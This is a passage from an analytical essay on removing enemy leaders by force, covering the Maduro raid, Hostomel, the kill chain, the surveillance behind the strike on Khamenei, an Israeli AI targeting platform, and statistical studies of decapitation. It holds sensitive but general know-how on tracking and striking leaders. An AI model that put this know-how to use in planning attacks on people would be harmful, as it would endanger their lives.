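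The Venezuelans had watched an American fleet gather for months and expected some kind of attack, so only its timing surprised them. That makes the weak defence outside the compound harder to explain. American jamming and bombing may account for it, or some commanders may have chosen not to fight. The Guardian reported that Vice President Delcy Rodríguez and her brother Jorge, who heads the National Assembly, had secretly promised American and Qatari officials that they would cooperate once Maduro had gone. The Venezuelan government called the report "fake" but did not address its substance, according to the Miami Herald. Even if the report is true, it would not show that they helped with the raid.

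Rodríguez took over as acting president. At the press conference, printed in Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), Trump said the United States would "run the country" until a proper transition. He also said Rodríguez was willing to do what his government thought necessary, and warned every Venezuelan political and military figure that Maduro's fate "can happen to them". He had prepared a second, larger wave of attacks but decided he probably would not need it.

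### Hostomel and Kyiv, February 2022

On the morning of 24 February 2022, about thirty Russian helicopters flew low from Belarus to Hostomel, a cargo airport on the north-western edge of Kyiv, and landed between 200 and 300 paratroopers. The plan resembled the one the Soviets had used in Prague. The paratroopers would secure the runway so that transport planes could bring in many more, and the combined force would enter the capital while an armoured column drove down from the border to join them. Russian commanders expected the operation to take only days.

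The Ukrainian guards at Hostomel airport were mostly young conscripts, because most of their brigade was fighting in the east. But they fired on the helicopters and shot down several. Ukrainian artillery then shelled the runway, and other units counterattacked that evening, so the transport planes turned back. Russian armour arrived the next day and captured the airport, but by then the runway was unusable and Kyiv's defenders were alert. The Russians fought in the suburbs for a month and withdrew around the start of April.

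Ukraine had some warning. The head of the CIA had told Zelensky in January that the Russians planned to seize Hostomel, and the air force had moved many aircraft and air defence units just before the attack. Zelensky turned down offers of evacuation and filmed himself with his ministers in the street on the second evening. Thousands of local volunteers took up rifles alongside the army.

Russia also lacked a plausible replacement for him. In January the British government had named Yevhen Murayev, a former member of the Ukrainian parliament, as a man the Kremlin was considering, which he denied. None of the candidates mentioned in the press had enough of a following in Kyiv to make officials obey him. Russia's intelligence services had recruited people inside the Ukrainian state, but they achieved little in the capital. The southern city of Kherson fell within a week, and Ukrainian prosecutors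 later accused several security officers there of treason. Even there, treason may not have been decisive, since the city is close to Crimea and the Ukrainians had failed to blow up the bridges on the way.

### Why some assaults work

The Russians at Hostomel had to survive for much longer than the Americans in Caracas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an isolated force has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without defeat. It then lasts two and a half hours with probability

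0.9^2.5 ≈ 0.77,

but a full day with probability 0.9^24 ≈ 0.08. This is why it helps to have troops on the spot. The Soviets in Kabul and the Americans in Panama were beside their targets when the shooting began. The raiders in Caracas came from the sea, but they only had to grab one man and leave, so they did not need reinforcements at all. Paratroopers who mean to hold an airport until a column arrives have no such way out.

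Access to the defender's security forces seems to matter even more, because it can cancel an advantage in numbers. Amin's men outnumbered the attackers at his palace three to one, but some of his protectors were working for the other side. Czechoslovakia had a large modern army whose leaders kept it in its barracks. The Americans had less help from inside Noriega's forces and used 27,000 troops to defeat a few thousand combat soldiers. Access to the other side can also help the defender. In May 2020 about sixty Venezuelan exiles, with two former American soldiers, landed by boat to overthrow Maduro. His intelligence service had informers among them, and his forces killed or captured most of the group within days.

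An attacker also does better against a defender who is small or divided. Panama had about 2.4 million people, and many of them wanted Noriega gone. Maduro had stayed in power after an election he appears to have lost, and his own vice president was prepared to govern without him. Ukraine had more than 40 million people, a president with a clear electoral mandate and an army that had been fighting Russian-backed forces for eight years.

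The successor is the condition that planners most easily misjudge. The attacker needs someone whom soldiers, policemen and clerks will obey the next morning, not just someone who is ready to take over, as Karmal was. That person often comes from the regime under attack. Indra could not command the Czechoslovak state in 1968, but Husák, who came from Dubček's own government, could in 1969.

Five famous cases cannot prove that all these conditions are necessary, and the conditions are hard to separate. Foreign agents can penetrate a divided government, for instance, and find a willing successor in it. But Kyiv met almost none of the conditions, and Russian planners seem to have assumed, without checking, that it met most of them.

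### Removing a ruler and ruling a country

An attacker needs far fewer soldiers to remove a ruler than to govern in his place. The US Army's counterinsurgency manual of 2006 suggests about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants, a rule of thumb with rather thin evidence behind it. For Venezuela's 26.9 million people, that comes to

26,900 × 20 = 538,000,

whereas a few hundred soldiers captured Maduro. The armies that occupied Czechoslovakia had about 35 soldiers for every 1,000 people at their peak, and the Americans in Panama had about 11. The Soviets in Afghanistan, with roughly 100,000 men for perhaps 15 million people, had about 7. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with fewer than 5.

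The Americans avoided this problem in Venezuela by leaving the existing army, police and ruling party in place and pressuring the person in charge of them. As with Hezbollah in 2024, this was coercion, and it worked because the leadership could still give orders.

Rodríguez has delivered much of what Trump wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026) credits American pressure with an amnesty law, looser ties with Cuba and Iran, and US control over Venezuela's oil sales. Her government released more than 800 political prisoners between January and May and extradited Alex Saab, who was accused of laundering money for Maduro. Maduro's removal by force did not bring the chaos some observers had predicted, although armed groups still control large parts of the country.

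Tocci (2026), in *Decapitation Without Collapse*, describes a tacit bargain in which Venezuela's regime gave access to its oil and stayed in power. She doubts that Iran's rulers would accept a similar one, because hostility to the United States is central to the Islamic Republic's identity. Venezuela's leaders had also used anti-American language for a quarter of a century, but they dropped much of it within weeks.

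The bargain has done much less for democracy. The Trump administration backed Rodríguez over Edmundo González, whom the State Department had called the rightful winner of the 2024 election, and over the opposition leader María Corina Machado. Rodríguez dismissed some of Maduro's allies, but Diosdado Cabello, whom American prosecutors have indicted, is still interior minister, according to the Congressional Research Service. Her new defence minister, a former head of military intelligence, is accused of grave abuses. A Venezuelan rights group counted 382 political prisoners still in jail in August. In July Rodríguez passed the constitution's 180-day limit for an acting president. Two earthquakes in June, which killed more than 6,100 people, gave both governments a reason to delay political change.

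Machado returned from exile on 25 October and is calling for an election in 2027. Seelke reports in *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy*, an updated edition of the congressional report, that American officials have suggested late 2027 or early 2028. They want Venezuela to renew its supreme court by the end of 2026 and its electoral council soon afterwards. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would start a six-month period for calling an election. Diario Las Américas' *Transición política en Venezuela es parte de un acuerdo bipartidista en EEUU* (2026) reported that the State Department posted this timetable on X and later deleted it. Rodríguez responded to the timetable by saying that decisions about Venezuela's transformation "are taken here".

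It is hard to tell how much of that reply was for show. The US government can withhold oil revenue, restore sanctions or send the helicopters again. But it has no other Venezuelan who could run the country tomorrow with the same army and officials, and each month of calm makes Rodríguez more useful to it. On 3 December there was still no election date, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026). *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (Mann, 2026) reported that Rodríguez told The New Yorker in November that she had never wished to take part in elections, and that she answered "I don't know" when asked whether she would run in the next one.

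## Finding a leader who moves and hides

American soldiers found Maduro within minutes, after intelligence teams had spent months learning where he would be. Airmen depend even more on such preparation. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that by about 2025 it would be possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). In 2003 American aircraft made fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders and killed none of them, but by 2025 Israel was killing dozens of enemy leaders.

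### From search to strike

Fogleman's phrase grew into a six-step sequence that airmen call the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines the steps, and each can fail differently.

| Step | What the attacker does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detects a possible target | The leader uses couriers and stays off the radio |
| Fix | Confirms who it is and exactly where | The tip is false, or the target is a decoy |
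| Track | Keeps watching until the weapon arrives | The leader moves, and the search starts again |
| Target | Chooses a weapon and gets permission | The bunker is too deep, civilians are too close, or a politician refuses |
| Engage | Orders and carries out the strike | The weapon arrives late or misses |
| Assess | Finds out what the strike achieved | Rumours or enemy denials hide the result |

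Speed helps with only some of these problems. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the Americans could sometimes photograph a new target, analyse the picture and pass the details to an aircraft within 12 minutes. But experts later had to visit the sites to learn whether the bombs had hit real vehicles or decoys.

Israel did not kill Ali Khamenei during the twelve-day war of June 2025, and officials have given different reasons. Defence Minister Israel Katz said there had been no opportunity, because Khamenei had probably gone into a bunker and stopped communicating, according to the American television station ABC15. Trump claimed at the time that the United States knew where Khamenei was hiding, and he had reportedly vetoed Israel's plan to kill him. Some of these accounts are compatible, since the Americans could have known which bunker Khamenei was in while Israel had no bomb that could reach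 him there.

The first bombs of a war can also make the attacker's intelligence sources useless, since leaders then change their routines and go underground. Israeli and American planners expected this in 2026, judging that Iran's leaders would be much harder to hunt once the war had begun, according to The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), which reprints a Financial Times investigation.

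### How long a tip stays good

Suppose a leader changes place on average every *T* hours. The chance that he is still there after a delay of *t* hours is then roughly

exp(−*t*/*T*).

With *T* = 4, he is still there 83% of the time when a weapon arrives after 45 minutes, and 37% of the time when it arrives after four hours.

The formula assumes that the tip was true, that nothing warns the leader, and that he does not come back. It also assumes that he is equally likely to leave in any given minute, however long he has stayed. If he instead moves exactly every four hours, and a spy sees him at a random moment of his stay, there is an 81% chance that he is still there after 45 minutes, but after four hours he has certainly gone. In either case, the delay starts when someone last saw him, which may be well before a commander hears of the sighting.

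The 2003 strike on Mansour took 45 minutes, and Saddam was moving every three to six hours, so the formula gives a 78% to 88% chance that he had not yet moved. The wrong address mattered more than the delay. If a tip has a 30% chance of being true, a 45-minute delay leaves a 25% chance of finding the leader there (0.3 × 0.83), and a weapon that arrived instantly would raise this only to 30%.

An attacker can avoid the problem of delay by tracking the target until the moment of impact. In June 2025 Israel redirected missiles in flight as Amir Ali Hajizadeh, Iran's missile commander, walked from an office to a nearby apartment, a former Israeli officer said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with reports that he died with his staff in an underground headquarters. An attacker can also predict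 where the target will be. The jets that killed Khamenei took off two hours and five minutes before their missiles landed, according to Barnes, Bergman and colleagues in *The CIA helped pinpoint a gathering of Iranian leaders. Then Israel struck*. They were flying towards a meeting that had not yet begun. If they had been chasing a sighting of a man who moved every four hours, the delay would have cut their chances of hitting him to 59%.

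Because leaders who survive the first strike will hide, an attacker wants to hit them all at once. If ten leaders are in ten places and each strike has an 80% chance of success, the chance of killing all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

If ten leaders are in separate places and each strike has an independent 80% chance of success, the attacker has a 68% chance of killing at least eight. For an even chance of killing all ten, each strike would have to succeed 93% of the time. If the ten are meeting in one place, and there is an 80% chance that the attacker has the right place and time, a single strike has an 80% chance of killing them all and otherwise kills none. This makes a meeting a very attractive target for an attacker who needs to kill all ten.

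On 28 February 2026 the attackers had some of this advantage, because many of Iran's senior officials had gathered in one compound. Even so, the head of Iranian intelligence escaped that day. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Mojtaba Khamenei, the future supreme leader, was badly injured but survived, partly because he had stepped into a garden.

### Dudayev's telephone

Dzhokhar Dudayev, a former Soviet air force general, led Chechnya's war of independence against Russia. By April 1996 he had survived for more than a year as Russia's most wanted fugitive, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Separatist Leader Killed in Chechnya, Top Aide Confirms*. Late on 21 April, a Russian missile killed him while he was talking on a satellite phone in a field near the village of Gekhi-Chu.

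In the same newspaper's *Chechens Drop Russia Talks After Leader's Death*, an aide said that two missiles from an aircraft had followed the phone's signal. Maclean's (1996) described a helicopter instead. The Russian daily Segodnya reported that Russian military intelligence had traced the phone with surveillance aircraft. The Moscow Times found no independent confirmation of Segodnya's account of the general who supposedly ran the hunt. Russian commanders in Chechnya denied killing Dudayev.

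Accounts also differ on who was on the other end of the call. Pape, in *Killing an enemy leader often escalates conflict and chaos*, writes that it was King Hassan II of Morocco, whom the United States had encouraged to mediate. The Russian newspaper Izvestia named an aide to the king, and RFE/RL's *10th Anniversary Of Chechen Leader's Death Noted* (2006) mentions a prospective Russian mediator. All three accounts agree that the call was about peace talks.

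Pape calls the operation flawless, but Russian sources told the news agency Interfax that the same technique had already failed four times in recent months. If each call gave the Russians a one-in-five chance (an invented figure), five calls would give them

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

or two chances in three. Dudayev knew the danger, and had said in March that he was convinced Moscow had ordered his assassination. But he could hardly negotiate from a secret headquarters in the mountains without contacting anyone.

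The strike was also hard to assess. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DUDAEV DEATH ALLEGED AND DENIED*, a former aide announced Dudayev's death, his current aides denied it, and Russian ministries claimed to know nothing. Dudayev's vice president, Zelimkhan Yandarbiyev, took over almost at once and refused to hold talks until he knew who had ordered the killing. Pape argues that the death hardened the Chechens and led to years of further war, but Yandarbiyev signed a ceasefire in Moscow within about five weeks. The ceasefire soon broke down. In August Chechen fighters retook Grozny, their capital, and Russia then agreed to withdraw.

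### Khamenei's bodyguards

The Russians had to wait for Dudayev to use his phone, whereas Israel could watch Khamenei's surroundings continuously. The Financial Times' sources said Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier. One camera showed where senior officials' bodyguards parked. Israeli analysts recorded where the guards lived, when they worked, which routes they took and whom they protected, until they had established a pattern of life.

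Watching the guards was useful because a leader can give up telephones more easily than all the people around him can. Iran restricted its guards' phones in 2025, but Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this was only a temporary setback, since people check their phones as soon as a shift ends. The regime had also made itself easier to watch. Berman (2026), in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, notes that Iran is believed to have used its cameras to pursue protesters. Iran had routed the country's communications through central hubs so that it could shut down the internet, and Israel could spy on officials by penetrating those hubs.

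The attackers had planned to strike at night, but they changed the time when the CIA learned that Khamenei would be at his compound during the officials' Saturday morning meeting. Israel used the cameras and its access to mobile phone networks to check that the meeting was going ahead. Two people told the Financial Times that the Americans also had a human source.

Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials. On the record, General Caine said only that it was a daylight strike by Israel, based on a "trigger event" and enabled by American intelligence. The Israeli military said attacking in the morning had helped it achieve surprise.

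The unnamed officials do not entirely agree. One told Michigan Public (2026) that Israel had located Khamenei through the cameras, but the Financial Times described them as one of hundreds of sources. An Israeli official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Khamenei and his closest advisers had met almost every week, whereas a CNN report carried by KQ2 said Iran's senior leaders rarely gathered with him. Officials may also have reasons to emphasise the cameras, since talking about them could frighten the surviving leaders and draw attention away from any spy still in Tehran.

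In 2003 the Americans had also combined an intercepted phone call with a human source before they bombed Mansour, and they still missed Saddam. Israel had watched Tehran for much longer, but it also had an easier target, because Khamenei did not live in hiding. On the morning he died, he was above ground at a well-known address. One of the Financial Times' sources said he had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not have reached. Israeli officials believe he felt safer in daylight, while some Iran experts think he expected to die a martyr. A month later, senior Israeli officials still could not understand why he and his advisers had gathered there when war was obviously close.

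### Has AI solved the problem?

In 2000 David Deptula, the planner of the 1991 air campaign, described a system that would monitor large areas continuously, learn what was routine and detect any change. He thought such a system was a long way off. One obstacle was that people could not look through so much material. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a new, classified AI platform now searches the data collected in Iran for clues to leaders' locations and behaviour. Raz Zimmt, who directs Iran research at the Israeli institute INSS and once served in military intelligence, said that much of this data had always been available but impossible to process.

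An Israeli source quoted by ABC15 called the system a "target production machine". It combines video, intercepted messages, satellite pictures and reports from spies to produce map coordinates, which a team of people then has to validate. Israel also uses social network analysis, a mathematical way of studying who deals with whom, to identify people whose job titles do not reveal their influence. No one has published the system's error rate.

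When a search covers many buildings, even a small error rate can produce far more false matches than correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader is in one of 10,000 buildings, and a program flags the right building 99% of the time but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 100 wrong buildings, so any flagged building has only about a 1% chance of being correct. If a second, independent source of the same quality flags the same building, the chance rises to about 50%, and a third raises it to 99%. Software can compare many sources quickly, but the sources have to be independent. Three reports that all derive from one intercepted call provide little more evidence than one report.

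AI mainly helps with finding, fixing and tracking leaders. It does not help bombs penetrate deeper, and it can only analyse what a sensor or spy has picked up. When Israel bombed the Assembly of Experts' office in Qom in March 2026, it expected dozens of members to be there, but they had met online. An Israeli official later said the aim had been to prevent the meeting, not to kill the members.

Israel's results since 2024 are still far better than the American record in Iraq. By the end of March 2026, its military claimed to have killed more than 250 senior Iranian officials besides Khamenei, a figure that presumably includes lower ranks than the tallies of about fifty do. Ali Larijani was among those killed, even though he had been moving between hiding places. The planners therefore seem to have been at least partly wrong to fear that they would lose their sources once the war began. But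 the success rate for 2026 is unknown because, unlike for 2003, there is no public count of the strikes that missed.

Some leaders have stayed hidden for a long time despite intense searches. Osama bin Laden evaded the Americans for nearly ten years after September 2001 by living without a telephone or internet connection and relying on couriers, one of whom led the CIA to his house. Nasrallah spent years in bunkers and survived several attempts on his life before Israel killed him in 2024. Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader, survived for a year in Gaza, a territory of about 365 square kilometres that Israel was constantly watching and bombing. Israeli soldiers killed him in October 2024 after coming across him by chance. His survival for that long suggests that surveillance and AI have not made hiding impossible.

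Mojtaba Khamenei's survival since March 2026 is weaker evidence. Only about a month passed between his election and the April ceasefire, and Israel may have held back since then for political reasons.

Both sides learn from each killing. After the June 2025 war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards hunted for Israeli agents and probably arrested some innocent people, according to New Lines Magazine's *Why the US-Israel Intelligence Campaign Matters* (2026). But the Americans had used that war to study how Khamenei and the Guards moved and communicated under pressure, a former official told Barnes and colleagues. Israel had also used a fake message to lure Iranian commanders to a meeting in a bunker, which it then bombed, anonymous officials told ProPublica. Commanders who know about this trick will be harder to lure, but they may also ignore a genuine summons.

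A leader can protect himself by meeting and calling people less often, although this makes it harder for him to lead. If each contact carries a 2% risk of death (again an invented figure), a leader who makes one contact a week has a 35% chance of surviving a year, since 0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35. One contact a month raises his chance to 78%, but leaves him only twelve contacts a year for running a war. Mojtaba seems to have reduced his contacts. In late March a senior Israeli official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Mojtaba "makes decisions from time to time".

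## What statistical studies of killed leaders show

Famous cases such as Iraq, Libya, Lebanon and Iran are too few to show how often the loss of a leader changes the course of a conflict, so several researchers have counted hundreds of killings, captures and failed attempts. Their main difficulty is that attacks on leaders do not happen at random.

A government may hunt a rebel leader hardest when his group is threatening to win, and find him most easily when the group is falling apart and his followers have started to inform on him. In the first situation the war will probably go on after his death, and in the second it will probably end, whether or not his death made any difference. A simple comparison of the months before and after a killing therefore cannot separate the effect of the death from the trend that led to it. The same problem arises with heads of state. Jones and Olken found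 in *Hit or Miss?* (working paper 2007, final version 2009) that attempts on national leaders are more than twice as likely in wartime as in peacetime.

### Comparing hits with misses

Their remedy was to compare assassinated leaders with leaders who narrowly survived an attempt. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded, because bad weather had stopped him from flying to Berlin and he had a train to catch. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, and killed bystanders. Such luck doesn't depend on the state of the country, so the countries whose leaders survived show roughly what would have happened in the others if their leaders had survived too.

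Jones and Olken searched three American newspapers for attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. They left out coups, and plots that never got as far as an attack. That gave them 298 attempts. In 251 of these the attacker actually used the weapon, and 59 leaders died. Guns killed the leader about 30% of the time and explosives only 7%. In its simplest form, their estimate is

effect = average change after a hit − average change after a miss,

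adjusted for the type of weapon and the number of attempts that year. Before the attacks, the two sets of countries had been much alike in their form of government, involvement in war and wealth, and in the leader's age and time in office. Only their populations differed noticeably.

Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year when an attempt to kill an autocrat succeeded than when it failed. Over the next twenty years, changes of leader were 19 points more likely to follow the country's own rules. The effect on democracy was still visible after ten years but had largely faded after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no effect on either measure, presumably because elections, parliaments and courts leave such a leader less freedom to shape institutions.

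The results for war are weaker. A leader's death had no detectable effect on whether a new war began. In wars with more than 1,000 battle deaths, it lowered the chance of continued fighting by 25 percentage points, but this result is only marginally significant and disappears in the post-1945 data. In smaller conflicts, it raised the chance of escalation by 33 percentage points, which is also only marginally significant.

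Anyone planning an assassination also has to count the misses, because three attempts in four fail. A failed attempt on an autocrat seems to lower the chance of democracy by about one point, perhaps because he cracks down afterwards. (This estimate is less reliable, since it compares years with and without attempts, and attempts do not happen at random.) The expected gain from trying is then

0.25 × 13 − 0.75 × 1 = 2.5 percentage points,

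which is a small return on a very risky policy.

### Rebels and terrorists

Studies of armed groups appear to contradict each other. The political scientist Jenna Jordan published the best-known pessimistic study in 2009. She examined 298 incidents (coincidentally the same number as Jones and Olken) from 1945 onwards, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) reported that 53% of the groups that lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70% of those that kept theirs. Jordan called decapitation "a misguided strategy". According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), she also warned that groups which survive may become more lethal under younger and more radical leaders.

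A comparison like this can make killing leaders look counterproductive even when it has no effect. A group that breaks up in its first months, before the state can find its leader, counts among the groups that kept theirs. In an invented example, 80 of 200 new groups collapse almost at once. The state later kills the leaders of 60 of the remaining 120. Half of those 60 groups eventually collapse, and so do half of the 60 whose leaders were not killed. The collapse rate is then 50% for groups that lost their leaders (30 of 60) and 79% for the rest (110 of 140, including the 80 early collapses).

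Bryan Price, a US Army officer, dealt with this problem in two ways in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012). He left out nearly all groups that had made fewer than four attacks or killed nobody. He also used a survival model, a method from medical research that estimates how likely a still-active group is to end in a given year. His sample contained 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008. By the end of that period, 71% of the groups that had lost a leader no longer existed, compared with 50% to 58% of the others (his totals do not quite agree). This is the reverse of Jordan's result, perhaps partly because Price excluded short-lived groups.

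In Price's model, losing a leader made a group 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end, depending on how long he assumed the effect to last. The effect was strongest for young groups. For a group that has existed for *t* years, he estimated that the loss multiplies the risk of ending by

e^(2.17 − 0.073*t*).

This is about 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2 after twenty. Price thinks there may be no real effect by then.

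Most groups can survive the loss of a leader even if it greatly raises their risk of ending. If a group has a 3% chance of ending in any year (an invented figure) and losing its leader multiplies that by five, the chance rises to 15% a year. The group still has a 72% chance of lasting two more years (0.85² ≈ 0.72). The rate in Price's data is similar, as 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years and about 69% lasted longer.

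Jordan tested whether a group survived for more than two years after losing its leader, and by that standard most decapitations fail. Price objected that this standard requires decapitation to be a "silver bullet", and compared it to rejecting chemotherapy because of its painful short-term side effects. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replied that when a group ends ten years after its leader's death, something else may have ended it. This is a good objection to the version of Price's model in which the effect never wears off, but Price also found a higher risk of the group ending when he counted only the year of the loss.

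Price's most useful check uses groups whose leaders died of illness or in accidents, because no government campaign can explain those deaths. These groups were about 2.5 times as likely to end as others, but the estimate rests on a handful of cases and falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) applied Jones and Olken's method to guerrilla wars. Of 118 attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, 46 succeeded. Compared with a failed attempt, a successful one raised the chance that the war would end that year by 27 percentage points and the chance of a government victory by 32 points. These effects are large, since only about 9% of the campaigns ended in an average year.

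Johnston's conclusion depends on the assumption that luck decided which attempts succeeded. This is more plausible for a gunman firing at a president than for soldiers raiding a rebel camp, because a raid often depends on an informer, and a movement about to collapse probably has more of them. Johnston checked that successes and failures were similar in terrain and in the government's wealth, form of rule and army size, but none of these shows who was winning just before the attempt. Some of the 27 points may therefore reflect that losing movements are easier to penetrate. This is less of a problem for his finding that insurgents killed fewer people after a leader's removal, because one version of that analysis accounts for how many they had killed the year before.

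| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (2009) | 298 incidents | The group collapses (within two years, in her statistical tests) | Groups that kept their leaders | 53% collapsed, against 70% |
| Price | 207 groups | The group stops attacking for at least two years, however long after the loss | Groups that had not lost a leader | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
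| Johnston | 118 attempts | The war ends, or the government wins, in the same year | Failed attempts | 27 and 32 points more likely |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define success, shown in the third column. In 1992 Peru captured Abimael Guzmán, leader of the Maoist Shining Path rebels. Johnston cites the capture as a success because it crippled the group's bid for power. But remnants of the group were still killing soldiers more than twenty years later, so a researcher who counts only the end of the organisation as success would have to record a failure.

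Jordan later looked more closely at why some groups survive, and in a 2014 article she attributed their resilience to bureaucracy and local support. Her later book covers more than 1,000 decapitation events against 180 groups and adds ideology to the explanation, according to Texas National Security Review (2021). Price argues that terrorist groups are fragile because they are violent, secret and held together by values, which makes them depend on charismatic leaders who are hard to replace. Jordan objected that this treats all terrorist groups as alike, when al-Qaeda in Iraq, for example, developed a bureaucracy even though its paperwork could expose it.

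### Drug cartels

Price excludes drug cartels from his theory because, although they are violent and secret, their members work for money, and a new boss can pay them as well as the old one did. Colombian police killed Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993. The cartel fell apart, but the cocaine trade continued. Price measures success by whether the organisation ends, so by that measure the killing succeeded, but it did little for governments that wanted less cocaine. A leaked American customs report of 2010, which Price cites, likewise found that removing key cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade.

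In Mexico, removing leaders has often made violence worse. The government began a campaign against the heads of the country's cartels in 2006. Gabriela Calderón and colleagues (2015) compared places where it killed or captured a leader with similar places where it did not, and found that killings rose among both traffickers and the rest of the population. Most of the increase among traffickers came in the first six months, but the increase among other people lasted longer. Removing a lieutenant raised violence mainly in towns on transport routes. Jason Lindo and María Padilla-Romo (2018) also found a large and lasting rise in murders where the government captured a cartel leader, and a smaller one elsewhere in his cartel's territory.

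A likely explanation is that lieutenants fight over the vacant post while rival cartels try to seize territory. The Sinaloa cartel split in this way after the United States arrested one of its founders, Ismael Zambada, in July 2024. By September his followers were at war with a faction led by his former partner's sons, and the fighting killed well over a thousand people in its first year.

A broken cartel may be both weaker and more violent, so a rise in violence does not prove that it is as strong as before. A government that wanted to break up the cartel could call this progress, though people living in the area would probably disagree.

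### Removing hubs from a network

A well-known result from physics seems to support decapitation. In 2000 Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási published simulations of networks in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many, as on the internet. The networks held together well when they deleted nodes at random, because this mostly removed minor ones, but soon broke into fragments when they deleted the hubs first.

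Suppose a headquarters is linked to ten district offices, and each office to ten agents, making 111 nodes. Every node can reach every other through the network, which gives 6,105 connected pairs. Deleting a node at random removes an agent 90% of the time, and 98% of the pairs then remain connected. If an attacker deletes the headquarters, the network splits into ten clusters of 11 nodes. Each cluster contains 55 pairs, so only 550 pairs, or 9% of the original number, can still communicate.

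The static model stops at the moment of the attack, so it in effect assumes that nobody is later promoted or makes a new contact. In a real organisation, a district head can move to headquarters the next morning, and the other offices can telephone him. Suppose, using invented figures, that the attacker needs 30 days to find each new chief and the organisation needs three days to appoint one. The organisation is then in fragments only a tenth of the time. To keep it broken, the attacker would have to kill chiefs about as fast as the organisation could appoint them.

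The model is more realistic for equipment, because a destroyed transformer stays out of service until someone repairs or replaces it. It may even understate the damage there, if the load from a destroyed station overwhelms its neighbours. For people, the model leaves out the competence of replacements. A newly promoted chief restores the links, but he may be less competent than his predecessor, and repeated killings use up the best candidates.

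### Bargaining with the successor

These studies give little support to the idea that killing a leader leads to a negotiated peace. In Johnston's data, killing a leader added 27 percentage points to the chance that the war ended and 32 to the chance that the government won, so the extra endings seem to have been victories rather than compromises. The margins of error are wide, however, and Johnston counted any ending favourable to the government as a victory, which could include settlements on the government's terms.

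In theory, a successor could make bargaining easier or harder. A leader who started a war may fear losing power if he ends it without a victory, while his successor can blame the war on him. Jones and Olken note that some economic models trace wars to such a gap between a leader's interests and those of his people. But if the movement splits, there may be no one who can make all its fighters obey an agreement. The successor may also be one of the younger radicals that Jordan worried about.

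Recent cases are mixed. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire two months after losing Nasrallah, but Iran has still not settled nine months after losing Khamenei. The samples of Jones and Olken, Johnston and Price all end by 2008, so none covers these killings or most of the American drone campaign. Jordan argued in 2012 that Johnston's results might be less favourable if he included the years after 2003, when many groups survived the loss of a leader.

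### Which findings apply to states

The difference between autocracies and democracies is the finding that applies best to strikes on national leaders, because Jones and Olken studied such leaders directly. An attacker has more reason to expect lasting change from killing a dictator than from killing an elected prime minister. But lone assassins made 59% of the attempts in their data, and nearly all the attacks took place in the leader's own country. A foreign air strike is part of a war, which may rally people behind the regime, so the 13-point shift towards democracy does not reliably predict what bombing would achieve.

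Democratisation also differs from paralysis, since a state can change its constitution after an assassination only if its institutions still work. Rwanda's president and army chief of staff died on the same plane in April 1994, yet the country's soldiers and officials organised the murder of at least half a million people over the next hundred days.

Price's estimates for terrorist groups should not be applied to states. An established state has the bureaucracy that Jordan associates with survival, it does not need to hide, and most states are far older than twenty years. The Islamic Republic of Iran was 47 years old in 2026. For a state of that age, Price's formula gives the absurd result that killing the supreme leader would have made it about a quarter as likely to collapse as before (e^(2.17 − 0.073 × 47) ≈ 0.28).

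The Mexican findings may apply to some states, especially those where commanders have their own troops and money and no succession rule they all respect. Libya after Gaddafi was in many ways similar to a cartel that had lost its boss.

Statistical studies have largely not tested Warden's own proposal. Johnston and Price counted only the removal of a group's top leaders, and Jones and Olken only the death of a country's most powerful politician. None of them measured the effect of a parallel attack on a whole leadership and its communications. The closest case is Iran in 2026, but a single case is too few for a statistical test.

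## Successors, spare command posts and plans for continuity of government

Killing a leader can paralyse a state only until somebody else takes control, and the attacker gains from the paralysis only by acting before then. If replacement takes *R* hours and the attacker needs *A* hours to exploit the confusion, decapitation by paralysis requires

*R* > *A*.

In Iran in June 2025, the gap in command lasted long enough for Israel's aircraft to exploit it, but in Lebanon in 2024 it was apparently too short for Israel's ground troops to do the same.

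*R* is hard to state as one number because a state has to replace several things, which take different amounts of time. It needs a person who can do the work, and a deputy who already shares it may be ready at once. That person needs the legal powers of the office, which may require an oath or a vote. Engineers have to repair or reroute communications before orders can get through. Soldiers, officials and the public also have to accept the new leader's right to give orders, which can take weeks.

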